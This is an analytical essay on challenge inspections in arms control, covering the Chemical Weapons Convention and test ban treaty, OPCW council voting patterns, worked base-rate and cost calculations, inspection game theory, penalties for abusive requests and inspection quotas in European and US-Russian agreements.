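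American officials now had to consider foreign inspections of their own weapons laboratories and intelligence sites, and Washington began to retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections. In 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker version that gave the inspected state more control over access. The final treaty kept "anywhere" but replaced "anytime" with a five-day timetable, and it used managed access to limit what inspectors could see.

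Britain had meanwhile tried to make inspections less insulting. In 1989 it proposed "ad hoc" inspections, which a member could request without alleging a violation. Inspectors would check only whether the treaty banned an activity or required members to declare it. According to Asada, developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories.

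The blocking vote was a compromise between governments that wanted the council to control inspections and governments that wanted no political filter. It favored the second group, because the council could vote to stop an inspection but the rule would let almost every inspection go ahead. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 10 August, brought the negotiators' work together, and the treaty opened for signature the following January.

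The United States also limited what the council could do after an inspection. It strongly opposed letting the council or the conference rule on whether a state had broken the treaty. The final text requires the council to "address" any concerns about a violation or about abuse of the right to request an inspection, but does not require it to reach a verdict.

Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing in the same book as Asada, recalls that in 1992 some of those involved expected members to use the procedure at least three or four times a year in the treaty's early years.

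### Rehearsing an inspection

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. The trials used teams of about ten, but the workshop's scenario assumed 30 inspectors for Chamberlain, which covered about 280 hectares and had some 50 structures. In the scenario, it was hard even to find the inspectors seats on commercial flights, and four arrived a day before the other 26.

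The trial inspections revealed problems that were not obvious from the treaty's text. In Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and those who spoke Spanish understood about three-quarters of what they heard. In a British trial, the person playing the accusing country's observer had a list of secrets to find out. When the hosts shut the observer in a small room, the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up. Inspectors also became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

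The most recent rehearsals have concentrated on training inspectors. In December 2024, the OPCW held a workshop for 16 people on the practical side of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised both in Slovakia, using real chemical warfare agents. This should help inspectors collect reliable samples. But none of the events the OPCW listed for that year rehearsed the 12-hour vote, and inspectors at a training ground don't have to deal with an owner trying to protect a trade secret.

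The same update shows how a state could slow an inspection without winning any votes. Members must issue long-term visas to inspectors and name the entry points that teams will use. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had named no entry point, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. More than half had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The OPCW also wanted more agreements with members on providing aircraft at short notice. These gaps probably reflect neglect more than bad faith, but a host could exploit them to gain another day.

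### Why nobody has asked

By July 2025 no member had asked for the CWC's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either. But governments did have suspicions. At a review conference in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, and it also named Sudan as a concern. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantánamo Bay. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the American under secretary for arms control, said challenge inspections might in some cases be the best way to settle such concerns.

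Fear of retaliation is one reason states hold back from requesting inspections. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran replied that the United States was violating the treaty, partly through its own legislation. If the United States had requested an inspection, Iran could have requested one in return, and the United States would have had little hope of finding the 31 votes to stop it. The United States would then have had to admit inspectors or break the treaty by using the 1998 law to refuse them. A weak screen makes it easier for a request to succeed, but it can also discourage requests because the accuser knows that a counter-request will get through just as easily.

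Retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, though. Many members have no nuclear laboratories or large chemical industries to protect, yet none of them has requested an inspection. Britain also made no request, even though it was confident that it could protect its most sensitive buildings.

Another worry is that an accusation could expose intelligence. An accuser must give "all appropriate information" to support its concern, and the workshop's participants expected leaks because Council members pass what they learn to their governments. But the treaty does not require the accuser to reveal its sources, and the observer can give inspectors details in confidence. This worry may well have mattered over Iran, where much of the American case was probably secret. It explains little in the cases of the tear gas in Ukraine, where the first evidence came from Russian television, and Alexei Navalny,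 whose poison the OPCW had confirmed.

Those two cases suggest a simpler obstacle: a challenge inspection needs a known location. Laboratories could identify the poison in Navalny's body but not where it was made. A few grams of nerve agent can be made in a small room almost anywhere in Russia. According to Asada, negotiators thought inspections should be able to detect quantities of about one tonne. The procedure is much better suited to finding a hidden factory than the small amount needed for an assassination.

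Even an accuser that names the right site risks an inconclusive result. In the invented case, the inspectors find no listed chemicals but leave with several doubts unresolved. D.I.R.E. then tells the council that the request was frivolous and demands compensation. The public may also take a failure to find evidence as proof of innocence. Asada argues that this would make it harder for a country such as the United States to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected.

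The workshop's participants expected a guilty state to refuse inspectors entry to an incriminating building, because refusal would harm it less than exposure. An accuser could point to the refusal, but might still have to persuade other governments that the host was hiding a weapon and not a trade secret. This difficulty seems to be members' strongest reason for caution. It follows from the treaty's bargain, in which managed access made it acceptable to let nearly every request through but also made each inspection less likely to be conclusive.

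### The routes that members use instead

Members have found other ways to send inspectors. These include the special missions to Syria and technical assistance visits, which a state requests for itself, as Ukraine did over tear gas. Russia also seems to prefer this route. In November 2026 the newspaper Izvestia reported that Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

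An invited visit avoids fights over access because the host wants the inspectors there, and the request does not have to accuse anyone. But the inspectors can see only places the host controls. Inspectors invited by Ukraine can examine a grenade in a Ukrainian trench, but not the Russian factory that might have made it. An invited visit therefore cannot replace a challenge inspection when a country is suspected of hiding a weapons plant.

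These alternatives also cannot explain why no member requested a challenge inspection in the early years. The large missions to Syria began only after it joined the treaty in 2013, and by then the challenge inspection had gone unused for 16 years. Caves and Carus note that no member was known to have used chemical weapons during the treaty's first 15 years. Governments that only suspected a secret programme, or had found gaps in a declaration, could raise their concerns privately, as Britain did.

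Syria is the most revealing case because members chose a route that required more support than they needed. Supporters of the 2016 inspections needed 28 votes to order them and got exactly 28. A single government could instead have requested a challenge inspection, which would have needed only about ten members not to oppose it. Two years later, the full membership voted 82 to 24 to create a team that could name those responsible for certain chemical attacks in Syria.

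The supporters of those decisions may have wanted broader powers than an 84-hour inspection provides. They probably also valued the vote itself, because it makes 28 governments responsible for the inspection. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to bear the retaliation alone, along with the embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Requiring a vote to approve an inspection is an obstacle for an accuser, but it also gives the accuser political cover that a vote to block one does not.

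### What an unused screen can show

Governments that want a strong screen often fear many abusive requests. The CWC's record gives little support to this fear, since its screen blocks almost nothing and yet has let through no abusive requests in 28 years. If such requests came at random and at a steady average rate, 28 years without one would be unlikely unless they averaged fewer than about one every nine years.

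The same calculation seems to discourage honest accusers as well as malicious ones, however, which makes the record hard to interpret. If members began to use the procedure regularly, retaliation might come to seem normal and abuse might follow. The lack of requests does suggest that something other than the council's vote deters members. Almost any request would survive the vote, so abolishing it would change very little.

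Disuse also makes further disuse more likely, because the longer members go without a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first one will be. The workshop's participants thought one or two a year would be healthy, and Britain has argued that regular use would strengthen deterrence. Many developing countries regard a challenge inspection as a last resort. India compared it to entering someone else's house, which it said should not become routine.

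In 2000 South Africa suggested a purely technical inspection, between routine visits to chemical plants and politically charged challenge inspections. This resembled Britain's idea of 1989, and Asada thinks members would be just as reluctant to take on the extra burden. He proposes instead that a government set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection of a friendly state over a technical question about compliance. The vote would almost certainly not stop it. But the question would have to be genuine, because the workshop's participants warned that a request without a proper basis could harm the treaty as much as having no inspections at all.

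## Working out what a screen saves and what it costs

No government has ever put an inspection request to a vote under either treaty, so nobody can count how many false or true accusations the votes stop. A treaty designer can still assume some numbers and work out the trade-off between letting false accusations through and blocking true ones. The worked examples here use only invented numbers, to show which quantities matter most and how much a small change in one can affect the result.

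### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitoring network records 10,000 events a year and wrongly flags ten of them as violations. It is right about 99.9% of harmless events, which sounds excellent. Real violations are rare, at 0.1 a year or one a decade, and the network detects 90% of them. In an average year it therefore produces 0.09 true alarms and ten false ones, and the share of alarms that are genuine is

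0.09 / (0.09 + 10) = 0.9%

More than 99 alarms in 100 are false, simply because harmless events are so much more common than violations.

Now add a screen, such as a panel of seismologists, that passes 70% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. Each year 0.063 true accusations and 0.5 false ones survive:

0.063 / (0.063 + 0.5) = 11%

The panel cuts mistaken accusations from ten a year to one every two years, and an accusation that passes the panel is about 12 times as likely to be true as an unscreened alarm. But the panel also rejects 30% of true alarms, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 63%.

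A screen's quality depends on the ratio of the share of true alarms it passes to the share of false alarms it passes, here 70% to 5%, or 14. A panel that passed 70% of both would miss just as many violations, and the alarms it passed would be no more credible than before screening.

The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Violations a year | Raw alarms that are genuine | Surviving accusations that are genuine |
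|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 56% |

Analysts can estimate the false alarm rate by checking past alarms, but nobody knows how often states test nuclear weapons in secret. An American official who believes China has done so for years starts from the bottom row, while a seismologist who has spent a career studying earthquakes may start from the top one. They can look at the same signal and disagree in good faith about what it means.

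The calculation also assumes that the panel is equally good at recognising every violation. But the panel will probably struggle with the same small tests that the network barely records, so the detection rate for a careful violator's tests could be well below 63%.

### When the evidence is good enough to act

Let *p* be the probability that the accused state has broken the treaty, *F* the cost of acting when it has not, and *M* the cost of doing nothing when it has. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

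*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed violation does 20 units of harm, a pointless inspection does 1, and a wrongful sanction does 30. An inspection then makes sense whenever *p*, the probability that the accusation is true, is above 1/21, or about 5%. A sanction makes sense only when *p* is above 30/50, or 60%. An accusation with an 11% chance of being true therefore justifies an inspection but not a sanction.

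Suppose inspectors then find incriminating evidence in 80% of real cases and 2% of innocent ones. If they find evidence, the probability of a violation rises from 11% to 83%, which is enough for the sanction. If they find none, it falls to about 2.5%. But the inspection also misses more real violations, so only about half of all violations now lead to a sanction.

Negotiators seem to follow this logic without doing the algebra. In 2016, the OPCW's council condemned Syria and ordered inspections there by adopting a compromise that Spain had drafted, with exactly the number of votes required. Deutsch (2016), in *Watchdog condemns Syrian government, IS use of banned chemical weapons*, reports that Spain's text left out the original American draft's mention of sanctions. The milder response may well have secured the necessary votes. Engineers face a similar choice. According to *Run Time Assurance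 for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a lift door can reopen needlessly quite often because people can take the stairs, but an automatic system that interrupts a flight to prevent a crash must almost never do so needlessly.

With the same costs, a designer can compare three policies by their average cost per year:

| Policy | Pointless inspections | Missed violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
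| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Inspect after every alarm | 10 | 0.01 | 10.2 |
| Inspect only what the panel passes | 0.5 | 0.037 | 1.24 |

The panel is clearly worth having here. Inspecting after every alarm would be better only if a missed violation did more than about 350 times as much harm as a pointless inspection. Some governments might say that missing a test of a new type of warhead would do that much harm.

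But *F* and *M* differ among council members. A small country that fears losing trade with the accused might set *F*, the harm from wrongly supporting an inspection, at 3. Its threshold is then 3/23, or 13%, so it will not support an inspection when the chance of a violation is 11%, even if it accepts every fact in the request. A government's refusal to vote yes is therefore weak evidence that it disbelieves the charge.

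### What happens to deterrence

A state that gains 1 by cheating and loses 1.5 if caught will hold back as long as

chance of being caught × 1.5 > 1

The panel lowers the expected penalty from 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is more than the gain from cheating, to 0.63 × 1.5 = 0.945, which is less. Although the panel looked worthwhile, it removes the deterrent.

The panel has only narrowly removed the deterrent. The state must face at least a 67% chance of being caught to be deterred, so a panel that passed 75% of true alarms would have kept the deterrent, as would a penalty of 1.6. The cutoff is this sharp partly because the example has a single potential cheat with a known gain. If many states stood to gain different amounts, lowering the chance of detection would gradually tempt more of them to cheat.

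If cheating rose to two violations a year, the panel's total cost would rise to 15.3, more than the 10.2 for inspecting after every alarm while cheating stays rare. The break-even point is about 1.3 violations a year. So the case for a strict screen depends on something else keeping cheating rare.

The arithmetic also rests on two other assumptions. The first is that the violator keeps its gain even when caught. That is roughly right for a nuclear test, because scientists cannot unlearn the results, but a state that loses a hidden chemical stockpile loses the gain as well. If being caught cancelled the gain, a 40% chance of being caught would be enough to deter. The second assumption is that every violator who is caught is punished. If only half of all violations lead to a sanction, as in the example with inspectors, the expected penalty is about 0.76, and each additional vote between the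 finding and the penalty lowers it further.

*The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, claims that American officials in the 1970s took a more relaxed view and assumed the "mere possibility of detection" would deter Soviet violations. The foundation is a conservative think tank critical of that policy. The assumption can hold when the gain from cheating is small or the penalty is very large, but it does not hold in general.

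### Running one vote through both rules

The panel was neutral because its pass rates depended only on whether the charge was true. A council of governments may vote by alliance instead. An extreme council might approve 90% of requests against an isolated state and 10% of requests against a state with many allies, whatever the evidence. Only 0.9% of the accusations it approves would be genuine, the same share as with no screen at all. The isolated state would have an 81% chance of being caught if it cheats, which deters it, but it would also have to admit inspectors after nearly every false alarm. The state with allies would have only a 9% chance of being caught, so it could cheat with little risk.

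The same votes can lead to an inspection under one voting rule but not under another. Suppose a council has 51 members, including the accuser and the accused, who cannot vote. Of the other 49, 25 want an inspection, ten oppose it and 14 abstain. Under the test ban's approval vote, the accuser needs 30 votes and has 25, so there is no inspection. Under a blocking vote like the chemical treaty's, the opponents need three-quarters of the council, or 39 votes, and have ten. The inspection goes ahead, and would even if all 14 abstainers joined the opponents.

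The same exercise can be applied to three real votes in the OPCW's 41-member council. In April 2017 Russia and Iran proposed a separate expert mission to investigate the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and lost by 21 votes to six, according to OSW (2017), a Polish research institute. In April 2018 Russia proposed a joint British-Russian investigation of the Skripal poisoning. The UK government (2018) put the result at six for and 15 against, with 17 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records that 29 members voted in July 2020 to give Syria an ultimatum over its chemical weapons, with three against. These votes show how a real council split, though none was on a challenge inspection. The approval column uses a threshold of 25 votes out of 41, roughly the test ban's proportion.

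| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained or absent | Approval vote (25 for) | Blocking vote (31 against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission to Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | 6 | 21 | 14 | Fails | Goes ahead |
| Joint Skripal investigation, 2018 | 6 | 15 | 19, and one not entitled to vote | Fails | Goes ahead |
| Ultimatum to Syria, 2020 | 29 | 3 | 9 | Passes | Goes ahead |

The blocking rule lets through a proposal with six supporters as easily as one with 29, so the accusing government has to do any real screening itself before it files a request. The approval rule separates the three proposals, but whether it separates true charges from false ones depends on why governments vote as they do.

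This comparison assumes that governments would vote the same way under either rule, and some would not. Under a blocking rule, abstaining in 2018 would have helped Russia's proposal, so some of the abstainers would surely have voted no. Even so, at least 16 of the 19 governments that abstained or stayed away would have had to vote no to block it.

Alliances can also protect a request. According to Vesti, Russia's envoy to the OPCW complained on 24 November 2026 that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the council's seats. If he is right, that group has at least 14 seats. It could prevent any request by one of its members from being blocked under the blocking rule, but it would need 11 more votes to get the request approved under the approval rule.

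### How far alliances predict votes at the OPCW

The OPCW began publishing how each member voted in 2018. FDD counted 40 recorded votes up to March 2023. According to the table in its *Two Years On, Syria's Suspension from the OPCW Was Beneficial* (2023), China sided with Russia in 39 of them and Iran in 38. Many of these votes were about budgets and annual reports. Governments that side with Russia on nearly everything are not weighing the evidence about each chemical attack.

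It is useful to compare the vote on suspending Syria's voting rights with a budget vote, because states don't need evidence about sarin to vote on a budget. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists the votes on that year's budget and on the suspension, which passed by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. Of the 15 states that opposed the suspension, nine also opposed the budget and none voted for it. None of the 87 that supported the suspension opposed the budget. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if states voted in two fixed camps. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the budget included money for the team that investigated attacks in Syria.

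Russia's two failed proposals also drew most of their support from the same governments, though they concerned unrelated crimes. After the 2017 vote, Shulgin thanked Algeria, China, South Africa and Sudan on Russia's behalf (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, 2017). A year later, when the proposal concerned a poisoning in an English city, China, Iran, Algeria and Sudan backed Russia again, joined by Azerbaijan, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio Farda. Five of the six votes for that second proposal came from governments that had supported the first.

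Western governments vote just as uniformly. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, compares the votes on the 2021 suspension and the 2018 decision to create the investigation team. The Western group cast 28 of its 29 votes in favour both times. The evidence against Syria was strong, so these governments could follow both the evidence and their allies. The votes don't show how they would treat a well-founded charge against a member of their own group.

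Governments in the middle behave differently. The Trench found that 64 of the OPCW's 193 members, a third, changed category between the two votes. None went from yes to no. Of the 24 that voted no in 2018, ten did so again in 2021, two switched to yes, eight abstained and four did not vote. Of the 34 states that abstained on Syria's suspension, 20 had voted for the budget and only three against it, so most of them do not belong to a Russian camp.

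Evidence is one possible reason for the shift. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators had blamed Syrian forces for three attacks, the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020). In the council vote that July, Algeria, Sudan and South Africa abstained, although all three had backed Russia in 2017. But the votes were also on different questions, and a government could oppose a new investigation team on legal grounds in 2018 and have no such objection to a penalty three years later.

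If evidence did change these governments' votes, it mostly changed them from no to abstention. That helped the accusers in the full conference, which counts only yes and no votes, and raised their share from 77% to 85%. It would not have helped them in a council that requires a fixed number of yes votes.

Governments also react to what a decision would cost them. In late 2023, OPCW members voted on whether to recommend limits on sales of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) reports a result of 69 to ten, with 45 abstentions, the most abstentions in any recorded OPCW vote. The case against Syria was no weaker than in 2021, but this proposal would affect other countries' trade.

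Opponents give other reasons for their votes. Many of those who voted against suspending Syria worried about politics taking over the organisation and questioned the legitimacy of the investigation team, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has complained that members now call for votes by default when they used to seek consensus. Some of these objections may be sincere, but Russia's are hard to credit because it helped set up an earlier joint investigation by the organisation and the United Nations, then vetoed its renewal after investigators blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

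An abstention can also hide a firm opinion. When Laos abstained in 2021 on a Russian proposal to cut passages about the investigation team from an annual report, its delegate said the abstention was "meant to reject those paragraphs", according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Secret ballots suggest that Russia has more sympathisers than open votes show. It won 51 votes for a council seat in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, and 46 in 2026, according to UNN. In open votes on Syria in recent years, it had rarely won the support of more than 15 other governments. But a government could want Russia on the council without excusing Syria, and each could vote for two candidates.

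Alliances therefore seem to decide how states at both ends vote, while evidence and cost have some effect on the states in the middle, whose votes decide whether a request is approved. A strong case can win their votes, as one did in 2020, but that case followed years of investigation.

### What game theory adds

The calculations so far assume that cheating happens at a given rate. In an inspection game, the potential violator chooses whether to cheat and takes the inspector's likely behaviour into account. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces these models to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the goal as, ideally, an inspection scheme that leads the other side to obey the rules.

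The simplest version has one inspector and one state that might cheat. They choose at the same time, and an inspection catches any violation. With the values used above, no fixed plan is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector stops, the state cheats. The game settles only when both act unpredictably. The inspector inspects two-thirds of the time, so cheating just breaks even (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). The state cheats 1/21 of the time, or about 5%, so inspecting just breaks even.

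That 5% rate of cheating is the threshold for acting, *F* / (*F* + *M*), which does not depend on the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 3 would let the inspector inspect half as often, but the rate of cheating would stay the same. Halving the cost of a pointless inspection would cut cheating to about 2.4%. In this model, making inspections cheaper and less offensive reduces cheating more than making penalties harsher.

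An inspector does better still if it can commit in advance to how often it will inspect. If it promises to inspect slightly more than two-thirds of the time, and the other state believes it, that state never gains by cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies this case as "inspector leadership". A member of the test ban treaty could not make such a promise, because each inspection would need 30 votes when the time came. A member of the chemical treaty could come close to making one, but none has tried.

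Rationing inspections weakens deterrence even when each inspection is perfect. Dresher's model gave the inspector fewer inspections than there were periods to cover. For example, the inspector might have one inspection for two years, and the other state can see when it has been used. The other state can then cheat safely in the second year if the inspection has been used, or in the first if the inspector always waits. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first year 40% of the time, but the other state can still expect to gain 0.4 by cheating. With one inspection available every year, it would lose 0.5 by cheating.

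Later models allowed for mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes imperfect inspection games, which include the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation. Wittman (1989) used similar reasoning in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* to examine when an agreement can survive without an outside enforcer. One of his paradoxes is that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. The simple game gives the same result. If an inspection finds only 70% of violations, the inspector has to inspect 95% of the time to make cheating break even, compared with 67% if it finds them all.

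Barry O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that a better system makes suspicious evidence more reliable but also makes cheating less likely, since the other side would probably not dare. Rarer cheating makes any given accusation less credible. In the base-rate table above, a fall in cheating from 0.1 to 0.01 violations a year cuts the credibility of a surviving accusation from 11% to 1.2%. Many ambiguous accusations could therefore be a sign that a treaty is working, but they could also mean that violators have learned to hide.

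Most of the simple models assume that evidence is either present or absent. O'Neill objects that evidence comes in degrees. The Lop Nur signal, with a suggestive wave pattern at one good station, is an example. Another common assumption is that each side knows what the other stands to gain. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) sensibly drops this assumption. In the deterrence example, an expected penalty of 0.945 stops a state that gains 0.9 by cheating but not one that gains 1, and no intelligence agency can measure another government's motives that finely.

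In a repeated game, two rivals may keep a treaty without any court or police because each expects the other to stop complying if it catches a violation. False alarms make this arrangement fragile. Suppose the treaty is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and either will abandon it for good after any accusation that survives the panel. If a false accusation survives every two years on average, the treaty will last only about two more years on average and is worth about 1 in total. A state that cheats gains 1 and has a 63% chance of losing the treaty, which is an expected loss of about 0.63. It will therefore cheat, even though permanent abandonment is the harshest punishment available.

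If the rivals wait for an inspection before they react, and inspectors wrongly find evidence in 2% of innocent cases, a mistaken breakdown happens about once a century. That makes the treaty worth far more, so the threat of losing it is stronger. Suspending it for a little over four years would be enough to deter cheating, although only half of all violations now lead to a suspension. The one-off calculation misses this benefit of screening in a long relationship, where removing false alarms can strengthen deterrence even though the screen also lets some violators escape.

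That conclusion relies on both sides seeing the same evidence and agreeing on what counts as a finding. If one rival acts on secret intelligence, the other may retaliate because it cannot tell whether it is being punished for a suspected violation or attacked on a pretext. China, for example, called the American accusation about June 2020 a pretext.

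## Making abusive requests costly or limiting their number

A treaty can discourage abusive requests without judging each one in advance. It can penalize governments that abuse the right to request inspections, or give each government a fixed number of inspections to use as it likes. The treaties banning nuclear tests and chemical weapons rely mainly on votes to screen requests, with mild penalties as a backup. Agreements on conventional forces in Europe and on American and Russian nuclear weapons set fixed numbers of inspections.

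### What an abuser stands to lose

Under the CTBT, the council can charge a government that makes a frivolous or abusive request for the Technical Secretariat's preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and suspend its right to sit on the council (Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty). The council can impose these penalties without asking the full conference, according to the American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The equivalent rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker.

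| | CTBT | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | The council rejects a request, or ends an inspection, because the request was frivolous or abusive | The council finds abuse when it reviews the inspectors' final report |
| What the council must do | Decide whether to impose penalties | Examine whether the accuser should bear any of the cost |
| Money | The cost of preparations | Any part of the cost of the inspection |
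| Rights at risk | Requesting inspections and sitting on the council, for a time | None named |
| Votes needed | 34 of 51 | 28 of 41 |

Both rules have gaps. A CTBT accuser can withdraw its request before the vote if it considers the matter resolved, and the penalty clause does not mention withdrawn requests. A government that wanted only publicity could estimate how many votes it would get, say the matter was resolved, and probably avoid a penalty.

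The clause also does not cover completed inspections. The council must still consider whether the accuser abused its right, but it would have to turn to the treaty's general enforcement article, which lets the conference suspend a member's rights if the member has ignored a request to correct a compliance problem. A government could probably correct a completed inspection only by apologising or paying. The CWC has the opposite gap because its rule on costs depends on the review of the final report, so a request that the council blocks in the first 12 hours probably costs the accuser nothing.

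### Who decides that a request was abusive

The same governments that vote on inspections also decide whether to penalize a country for an abusive request. The CTBT sets no special majority for penalties, so its ordinary rule for matters of substance applies, which requires two-thirds of all council members. Penalizing an accuser therefore takes 34 votes, four more than approving an inspection.

If the accuser and the accused both have seats and neither can vote, the 34 votes needed for a penalty must come from the other 49 members, so 16 loyal supporters are enough to protect the accuser. If a request fails with 27 votes in favour, a penalty could follow only if at least 12 of those 27 governments changed sides. Ten supporters would be too few to block a penalty. The penalties therefore threaten isolated governments far more than well-connected ones, although a great power with many allies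 is better placed to harass a rival.

A failed vote doesn't show that a request was abusive either, because members who abstain don't have to give a reason. The council would presumably have to decide separately that it was frivolous or abusive, again with 34 votes.

In the Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 14 members can block a penalty for an abusive request by not voting for it, and the accuser may be one of them. The convention excludes the accuser and the accused from the decision on whether to stop an inspection. It gives both the right to "participate" in the review afterwards but does not specify whether that includes voting.

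The evidence would also be awkward to use, because no neutral party has to tell a CTBT council whether the original suspicion was reasonable. The council would have the request, the monitoring data and the accused state's reply, and after an inspection it would also have the inspectors' report and an assessment from each side. The inspectors report only facts, and the Technical Secretariat does not have to evaluate their report.

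Members would have to infer an accuser's motive from circumstantial signs. The accuser might draw its search area around a weapons laboratory far from the tremor, or repeatedly file the same weak case. Fabricated data would be the clearest sign. Members could easily expose it if the accuser claimed to rely on the shared network, but they would have much more trouble exposing a doctored satellite image.

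### When an honest accuser finds nothing

Under the CTBT, an inspection that finds nothing is not in itself grounds for a penalty. The treaty's penalty clause covers "frivolous or abusive" requests and does not mention mistaken ones. A separate paragraph requires members to refrain from "unfounded or abusive" requests, but the word "unfounded" does not appear in the penalty clause. A request can also have good grounds and still turn out to be wrong, so an inspected state cannot prove that a request was unfounded just by pointing to a search that found nothing.

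The voting numbers also make a penalty unlikely. If 30 governments voted to send inspectors, at least 15 of them would later have to decide that the request had been abusive. Had the treaty been in force during the Kara Sea affair of 1997, the United States could have requested an inspection, found nothing and infuriated Russia without much risk of a penalty. An honest government with weak evidence and few allies is at greater risk, because it may lose the first vote badly.

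Even a small risk of punishment can deter honest accusers, because they should expect to be wrong most of the time. In the earlier worked example, a screened accusation had an 11% chance of being true, so inspectors would find nothing about 89% of the time.

Suppose that the accuser, like everyone else, counts a pointless inspection as a cost of 1 and a missed violation as a cost of 20. It also faces a one in four chance of a penalty worth 8 whenever its charge is false. Its own cost of being wrong rises from 1 to 3, and it will ask for an inspection only if the probability of a violation is above

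(1 + 0.25 × 8) / (1 + 0.25 × 8 + 20) = 3/23 = 13%

Without the penalty, this government would request an inspection if the accusation had at least about a 5% chance of being true. With the penalty, it would not request one even at 11%, although an inspection would then be well worth it for the membership as a whole.

A penalty does more good than harm only if the council can tell malicious requests from honest mistakes. If it punished half of all malicious requests and one in 50 honest mistakes, the penalty would deter abusers far more than honest accusers. A council whose members vote with their allies would punish both at about the same rate. The penalty would then deter the accusers who cared most about it, and a government with a sincere but uncertain suspicion may care more than one that badly wants to see inside a rival's base.

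There is no record of how governments react to such penalties. The CTBT's penalties have never applied because the treaty is not in force, and the CWC's rule is also untested. The CWC's rule is mild, which suggests that members have had reasons other than fear of being charged by the council for not requesting challenge inspections.

### How large the bill could be

Field exercises show roughly what an inspection costs. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, put the five-week rehearsal in Jordan at an estimated 10.3 million US dollars, including equipment and services that governments donated. CTBTO's *High level group observes IFE14's field activities* puts the total for the same exercise at around ten million. Hartman's figure for the 2026 exercise in Namibia converts to roughly nine million.

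The Jordan exercise is a reasonable guide to the cost of a real inspection because it used 40 inspectors and covered about 1,000 square kilometres, the treaty's limits for an inspection without drilling. A real inspection would save money by not needing people to play the accused government. But it could last 60 days or more, and its equipment would have to travel by air, which would add to the cost.

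A state that made an abusive request under the CTBT would pay much less than ten million dollars, because the treaty mentions only the cost of preparations. If the council rejects the request within four days, the staff will have done little beyond packing equipment and booking flights. Under the CWC, an abuser could in principle have to pay for the whole inspection, though CWC inspections are far shorter and should be cheaper.

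Even the full ten million would not deter a large state that wanted a look at a rival's weapons programme. If it saw a one in five chance of having to pay, its expected cost would be two million. The same fine might severely damage a poor state's finances. A fine in proportion to national income would be fairer, but the loss of rights is the more serious deterrent. A suspended government could still get around it by asking a friendly one to file the next request, since any member can request an inspection of any other.

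### Giving each state a fixed number

A treaty can set a quota on how many inspections a state may make, how many it must accept, or both. A government that wastes an inspection has one fewer left. The host has little or no right to refuse a request that falls within the quota, so nobody has to decide whether the request is abusive.

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document is a political agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to exchange and check military information. New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

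| Agreement | Inspections a state had to accept each year | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 15% of the number of its declared units and sites holding limited weapons, once the initial reductions were over | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Three inspections of a chosen area, plus up to 15 visits to declared units | It has no expiry date, but Russia stopped taking part in practice after invading Ukraine in 2022 |
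| New START | 18 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* explains that New START's 18 inspections included up to ten at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers and up to eight focused on weapons that were not deployed. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the inspections would deter cheating because each side could find "discrepancies between what is reported and what is actually happening".

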